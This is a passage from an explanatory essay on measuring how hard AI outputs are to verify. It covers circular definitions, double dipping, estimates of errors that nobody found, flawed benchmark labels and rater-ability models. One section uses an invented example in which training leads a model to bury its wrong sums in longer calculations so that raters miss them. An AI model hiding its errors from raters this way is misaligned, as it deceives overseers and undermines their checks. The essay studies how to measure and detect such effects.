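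A model can reasonably replace people for comparing broad kinds of output once a sample of human verdicts shows that the model and people miss the same kinds of error under the same conditions. Researchers can use the model to identify which individual claims readers will fail to check only if the sample also shows that it misses the same claims as readers do. They need a new sample when they change the rater model or study a new writer model, since either change can alter which blind spots the two models share.

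## Is it circular to call a part unverifiable because raters missed its errors?

Suppose ten programmers review the leap-year function and none finds its fault. A researcher concludes that the function is hard to verify. When someone asks why they missed the fault, the researcher replies that the function is hard to verify. The reply explains nothing, so a critic could reasonably suspect that the whole idea of verifiability is circular.

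The suspicion of circularity combines four problems, which have different remedies. Researchers may have defined "hard to verify" as "missed by raters". They may have used the same verdicts to identify the hard parts and to show that raters do badly on them. They may be unaware of errors that no rater found. Or they may have measured detection on a model that training had already adapted to the raters' weaknesses.

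### When "unverifiable" only means "missed"

The American physicist Percy Bridgman is the best-known defender of defining a concept by its measurement. In 1927 he wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length is whatever people find by laying down a ruler in the prescribed way. Hasok Chang, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), traces Bridgman's concern with measurement partly to his laboratory work. Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, all the existing gauges broke down, and he had to invent new ones to measure the pressures he had reached.

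A Bridgman-style definition of verifiability might be that a part is unverifiable if most of ten raters fail to find its error within ten minutes. This definition is precise, and other researchers can repeat the procedure. But it makes "the errors that raters miss are in unverifiable parts" true by definition, even if the raters approved everything without reading it.

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method of measurement defines a concept, the method is automatically valid. A researcher who accepted the definition above could never say that ten minutes was too short or that the raters were careless, because verifiability would just be whatever result they got. Bridgman also held that, strictly, different sets of operations define different concepts, so ten minutes with a calendar library and ten minutes without one would measure different things. The philosopher Carl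 Hempel objected that science would then need endless concepts of length and temperature and could never give a unified account of anything. Bridgman later conceded that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

Bridgman's 1927 book already contains a better idea. He wrote that some theoretical concepts correspond only to the operations that define them, while others can be reached in several physically different ways. He thought stress inside a solid body was real in this second sense, but the electric field was not, since it can be detected only through the force and charge that define it. If raters' misses are the only evidence that a part is unverifiable, verifiability is like Bridgman's electric field. It is more like stress if the parts whose errors raters miss also take longer to check, or become easy to check when raters get a particular tool.

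A researcher could specify what makes a part hard to verify before collecting any verdicts. For example, they could classify functions as hard to verify if they fail on fewer than 1% of inputs. Finding that raters miss more faults in these functions would then be informative, because the prediction could have been false. Such predictions sometimes fail. In the experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined, cognitive complexity predicted how long people spent on code but was a poor predictor of whether they answered correctly.

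The researcher has to choose the features before looking at the misses. Someone who tries 20 useless features, each with a 5% chance of seeming to predict what raters miss, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that seems to. A feature also describes a kind of part, so predictions based on it will be wrong for some parts of that kind. For example, the leap-year function meets the 1% criterion but isn't hard to check for a rater who thinks of trying the year 2000.

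### Sorting and testing with the same verdicts

Suppose a researcher has 400 wrong parts. As in the earlier example of bugs, raters catch 80% of the errors in the easy half and 20% in the hard half. The researcher doesn't know which parts are easy, so one rater checks them all. The researcher labels the 200 parts whose errors the rater catches "verifiable" and the other 200 "unverifiable", then calculates a detection rate for each group.

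| Group | Easy parts | Hard parts | Detection, same verdicts | Detection, fresh rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Verifiable" | 160 | 40 | 100% | 68% |
| "Unverifiable" | 40 | 160 | 0% | 32% |

The fresh rater's results show a real difference between the groups, whereas the first rater's verdicts would have given 100% and 0% whatever the parts were like.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. In their example, people in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently under different conditions. They then split the data in two, trained a program on one half, and tested whether it could identify from the other half which judgment the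 person was making. The program was right more than 90% of the time, but it did about as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Splitting the data didn't prevent this because they had already used both halves to select the voxels.

When they removed the circularity by selecting the voxels from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the program did no better than chance at identifying which judgment the person was making. It still identified the category of object the person saw about 75% of the time, though this was less accurate than before. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one double-dipped analysis in 57 of them. They did not think that the main claims of all those papers were wrong.

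For verifiability, the remedy is to sort the parts with one set of raters and measure detection with another. The two sets of verdicts together also show how much the parts really differ. If two raters have the same average detection rate and make unrelated mistakes on any given part, then:

> variance of detection rates across parts = P(both catch the error) − P(one rater catches it)²

In the example, both raters catch the same 136 of the 400 errors, or 34%. If all the parts were equally hard, they would both catch only the same 25%. The variance in the catch rate across parts is therefore 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09. Its square root is 0.3, which matches true rates 30 percentage points above and below the average of 50%. The researcher can measure this spread without knowing which parts are hard, but sorting individual parts correctly takes more raters. If the researcher sorts them by the majority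 verdict of five raters, a new rater will catch 77% of the errors in one group and 23% in the other.

A selection rule that treats two conditions equally can still bias the comparison between them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a search tool helps raters find errors in hard parts. Twenty raters check each part without the tool and five check it with the tool, and the researcher selects the parts with the lowest average of the two detection rates. The rate from five raters varies more by chance, so the selected parts will mostly be ones where those five happened to miss the error more often than usual. If the true rate is 50% in both conditions, parts that average 40% will show about 46% without the tool and 34% with it, so the tool will seem harmful although it has no effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the same bias in brain data when one condition has more measurements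 than another.

The balanced score of Zhu and colleagues avoids the worst of this circularity because it sorts the answers with verdicts from one run and scores them with verdicts from another. But the same three models give both sets of verdicts, so a gap in a model's knowledge can affect both the sorting and the score. Using a second group of human raters removes the effect of chance, but they can share the first group's gaps in knowledge. If every programmer in a study learned the leap-year rule from a textbook that left out the 400-year exception, a second group who used the same textbook will also miss the fault.

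### Errors that nobody finds

Without unit tests, an answer key or planted errors, researchers know only about the errors that someone has found. The denominator of the detection rate leaves out the errors that everyone missed, so the rate is too high. The errors that are hardest to find are the most likely to be left out.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The same calculation works for errors. Suppose that rater A finds 30 errors in a long answer and rater B, working alone, finds 24, of which 18 are also on A's list. B has found 18 of A's 30 errors, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the errors, then:

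> estimated total = A's errors × B's errors / errors in common = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the raters have found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four of the estimated 40 seem to be left. If the answer also contained twenty errors that neither rater could catch, such as false statements about villagers who left no records, these counts would not change. The estimate would stay at 40 although the true total was 60, and B's detection rate would seem to be 60% (24 of 40) when it was really 40% (24 of 60).

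The estimate can be too low even when raters have some chance of catching every error. In the example with 400 wrong parts, each rater finds 200 and they share 136, which gives an estimate of 200 × 200 / 136, or 294. This is over a quarter too low because the errors that both raters find are mostly easy ones. The estimate can also be too high when raters have different expertise. If a historian and a programmer each find 20 errors and have only two in common, the estimate is 200, which could be far too high if they were looking at different parts of the answer.

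Planted errors help because the experimenter knows how many there are, so the share that raters catch can be measured and used to estimate the total number of natural errors. Suppose raters catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find 30 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there are 30/0.6 = 50 natural errors. But if raters catch only 30% of the natural errors, there are 100. The experiments with planted errors don't give a reliable correction for this difference, because planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than a model's own mistakes.

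Planting an error also requires knowing the correct version. An experimenter could change the date of *Inter gravissimas*, but couldn't knowingly plant a false claim about what most villagers thought in 1752 without first establishing what they did think. Planted errors therefore can't represent the errors that nobody can recognise.

### Faulty gold labels

Incorrect gold labels can also make parts look hard to verify. If a correct part is labeled "wrong", every rater who rightly approves it counts as having missed an error.

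Benchmarks for code show how common this can be, even after careful review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks from open-source projects, in which unit tests check whether a model's change to the code is correct. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having experienced software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to each, and keeping 500. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had re-examined 138 tasks that its model o3 could not reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and all of them had passed the original review.

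To see what such mistakes do to a detection rate, suppose that 100 programs carry the label "wrong" but 16 of them are actually correct. Raters object to 60% of the programs that really are wrong and to 10% of the correct ones:

> measured detection rate = (84 × 0.60 + 16 × 0.10) / 100 = 52%

The true rate is 60%. The effect on individual programs is worse. A rater will approve about 34 of the wrong programs and 14 of the correct ones, so the mislabelled programs make up 30% of the apparent misses, though they are only 16% of the set. If a researcher collects the programs that raters miss most often as examples of unverifiable code, many of them will be correct.

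The audit would also have left out most tests that are too weak to reject bad code. OpenAI chose tasks on which o3 often failed, and a model will usually pass a weak test. This selection would have favored tests that are too strict, which a model is likely to fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them.

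OpenAI's February audit used stronger checking than the original review, with twice as many engineers per task and a capable model whose repeated failures suggested where to look. This process could go on forever, because a still stronger checker might overturn the new labels. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) quote a description of this problem as the "infinite frustration" of relating every standard to a more ultimate one.

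Some parts can be checked completely. Comparing the leap-year function with a calendar library over a full 400-year cycle leaves no errors for a better rater to find. For the remark about villagers, no available checker is much better than an ordinary historian. Most parts fall in between, and for those a researcher can report how much the labels change as the checking gets stronger. If a second audit changes 20% of the labels and a third changes 1%, few mistakes probably remain, unless the auditors all share a misconception.

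### Measuring after a model has learned from its raters

If raters miss most of a trained model's errors, that doesn't show whether the parts containing those errors were hard to check all along or whether training made them so. If training removes the errors that raters notice, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that raters miss. So a researcher who suspects that training on human approval leaves errors in parts that people can't check can't confirm this by calling parts unverifiable because raters missed the errors in them.

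In the following invented example, training removes every error that raters catch. It also teaches the model to bury its remaining wrong sums in longer calculations, which makes them harder to find:

| | Wrong sums | Share caught | Wrong historical claims | Share caught | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80% | 100 | 20% | 50% |
| After training | 20 | 60% | 80 | 20% | 28% |

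If the model had not buried its sums, raters would have caught 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32 of the remaining 100 errors. The change in which errors remain therefore accounts for 18 of the 22 percentage points by which the catch rate fell, and burying the sums accounts for the other four. A researcher who sees only the second row can't separate these effects. They would also conclude that wrong sums are harder to catch than ordinary wrong sums were, because the catch rate they use to measure verifiability has changed with the model.

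The remedy is to set the scale before training and not change it afterward. The researcher defines kinds of parts by their features, measures detection for each kind on outputs from the untrained model, and then counts how many errors of each kind the trained model makes. Measuring detection again on the new outputs shows how much harder to detect the errors of each kind have become. Wen and colleagues did part of this by keeping the set of questions fixed, but they judged whole answers, so their result doesn't show whether errors moved from one kind of part to another.

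This remedy needs outputs that nobody has yet optimised for approval, which can be hard to get. A company may not release the earlier version of its model, and even a base model has learned from text that people wrote to persuade one another. The raters can change too. After a year of working with language models, people may have become better at spotting the models' typical mistakes or stopped looking for them. Giving the same fixed set of errors to new raters every year would show how much raters have changed.

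### Difficulty as a prediction

If most students get an exam question wrong, calling it hard doesn't explain why. But a test designer can use their results to estimate its difficulty and predict how other students will do, and that prediction can be wrong. Similarly, researchers can measure a detection rate on some raters and use it to predict the results for others.

The simplest model of this kind is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each rater an ability, *θ*, and each error a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale:

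> P(rater catches the error) = e^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*))

A rater whose ability equals an error's difficulty has a 50% chance of catching it. The chance is 73% if the rater's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below.

The odds of catching an error (the probability of catching it divided by the probability of missing it) are e^(*θ* − *b*), so the model predicts that the ratio of a rater's odds for two errors depends only on how much the errors differ in difficulty. Suppose that equally able, experienced programmers catch one fault 80% of the time and another 50% of the time. Their odds are 4 and 1, so any other rater should also have four times the odds on the first fault. If equally able students catch the first fault 60% of the time, their odds on it are 1.5, and their odds on the second should be 1.5/4 = 0.375, a detection rate of 27%. If the students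 actually catch the second fault 55% of the time, the two faults don't have fixed difficulties that hold for both groups.

This model leaves out false alarms, so researchers who use it must measure those separately. It also includes only one kind of ability. A historian may be better than a programmer at catching a wrong date for the papal bull but worse at catching the fault in the code. No single pair of difficulties would then fit both people, so a researcher would have to estimate difficulty separately for each kind of expertise.

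A measure can start from fallible human judgments and later be used to correct them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, an idea that began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. People had reason to use a mercury column because its expansion roughly followed what they felt. It then proved better than touch, because different observers agreed on the reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point, and physicists eventually worked out why heat makes mercury expand. Nobody now rejects a thermometer reading because the object felt cooler. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as science bootstrapping itself "in a legitimate and fruitful way".

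Raters' misses have the same role as the sense of touch. Suppose a measure of difficulty, first estimated from misses, also predicts how long new raters take and which tools will help them. If one small group then does surprisingly well on a difficult part, a researcher could reasonably trust the measure and attribute the group's result to luck. Verifiability research has not reached that stage, because its measures often fail to predict one another.

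Chang describes how a temperature scale went wrong outside the range where people could check it. In the 18th century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but mercury boils and glass melts at those temperatures. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to temperature. He later converted his clay scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which he could measure over a range that overlapped with both scales. The conversion gave 21,877°F for his air furnace.

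The chemist John Frederic Daniell criticised Wedgwood's results using ordinary knowledge. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it becomes bright red. Wedgwood's scale put its melting point four and a half times as high as a red heat visible in daylight, but melting silver did not take enough extra fuel or draught to account for such a jump. As Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any scale of high temperatures had to fit the good deal that people already knew about fire, fuel and melting.

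Researchers do something like Wedgwood's conversion when they use detection rates from programs with unit tests to draw conclusions about prose that has no gold labels. They can use the same two safeguards. First, they can look for an overlap where both an answer key and ordinary raters are available, such as historical prose that includes calculations. Second, they can compare the result with what everyone knows about checking. If a scale ranked the remark about villagers as easier to verify than the sum of four numbers, it would be sensible to conclude that the scale was wrong.

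### Agreement among unlike measures

Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of construct validity for qualities that no single measurement captures fully. They give the example of an imaginary test of how prone people are to anxiety. Scores on the test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That alone doesn't show that the test measures anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. The case becomes stronger if the scores also correlate with how tense a student's friends say he is, and hardly correlate with his career aims, because either check could have counted against the interpretation.

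Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, add that the measures must differ from one another. They discuss data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings for courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but the ratings for courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Two qualities measured the same way agreed far more than one quality measured in two ways, probably because children gave high marks for everything to classmates they liked.

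A study of verifiability could run the same test with two qualities and two methods. These correlations are invented:

| Correlation between | Value |
|---|---|
| How verifiable people say a claim is, and how plausible they say it is | 0.70 |
| How verifiable people say a claim is, and how often raters judge it correctly | 0.15 |
| How plausible people say a claim is, and how often raters accept it at a glance | 0.50 |

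With these results, people's verifiability scores would mostly reflect how plausible the claims seemed. A researcher who compared two people's scores, or a person's with a model's, might have found excellent agreement and missed the problem.

A measure can also fail by agreeing too well with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of social intelligence. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary sections correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but its vocabulary section correlated at 0.47 with the vocabulary section of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability. Verifiability could fail in the same way if detection rates, checking times and complexity scores were related only because longer parts of an output do worse on all three. A word count would then be just as useful.

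Disagreement between measures is harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests fail to correlate as expected, either test may be flawed, or the two may measure different things. The weak link between code complexity and correct answers could mean that complexity is a poor measure of verifiability. It could also mean that "verifiable" covers both the effort of checking and the chance of reaching the right answer, in which case researchers should report the two separately.

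Campbell and Fiske describe independence as a matter of degree, and measures of verifiability are seldom very independent. Detection rates and accuracy scores often rest on the same gold labels, and the same person usually supplies both the verdict and the time it took. If the labels are wrong, the measures will agree because they share the same errors. Agreement also cannot reveal an error that all of the methods miss.

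### What stays relative to the raters

Researchers can completely remove two of the four problems. Fixing the features in advance removes the circular definition, and testing with fresh raters removes the reuse of data. They can also avoid the moving scale if outputs from before the training still exist. They can only partly solve the problem of undiscovered errors. Planting errors lets them measure how many errors of a known kind raters miss, and stronger checkers find some of the rest, but no experiment can count the errors that nobody can recognise.

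The result still depends on who the raters are, but that doesn't make it circular, because a claim about particular raters can be tested. For example, a new group of programmers could disprove the claim that "programmers with ten minutes and no calendar library usually miss the fault in this function". Calling the function "unverifiable" without saying who is checking is a much larger claim. Ten failures to find the fault could not establish it, and one person who found the fault by trying the year 2000 would refute it.

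A researcher therefore has to decide whose checking matters before measuring anything. If experienced engineers will review a piece of code with a full set of tests, it is of little use to know how often students catch its errors in ten minutes. Measuring how often doctors catch errors in medical advice will probably make the advice look much safer than it is for patients reading it at home.
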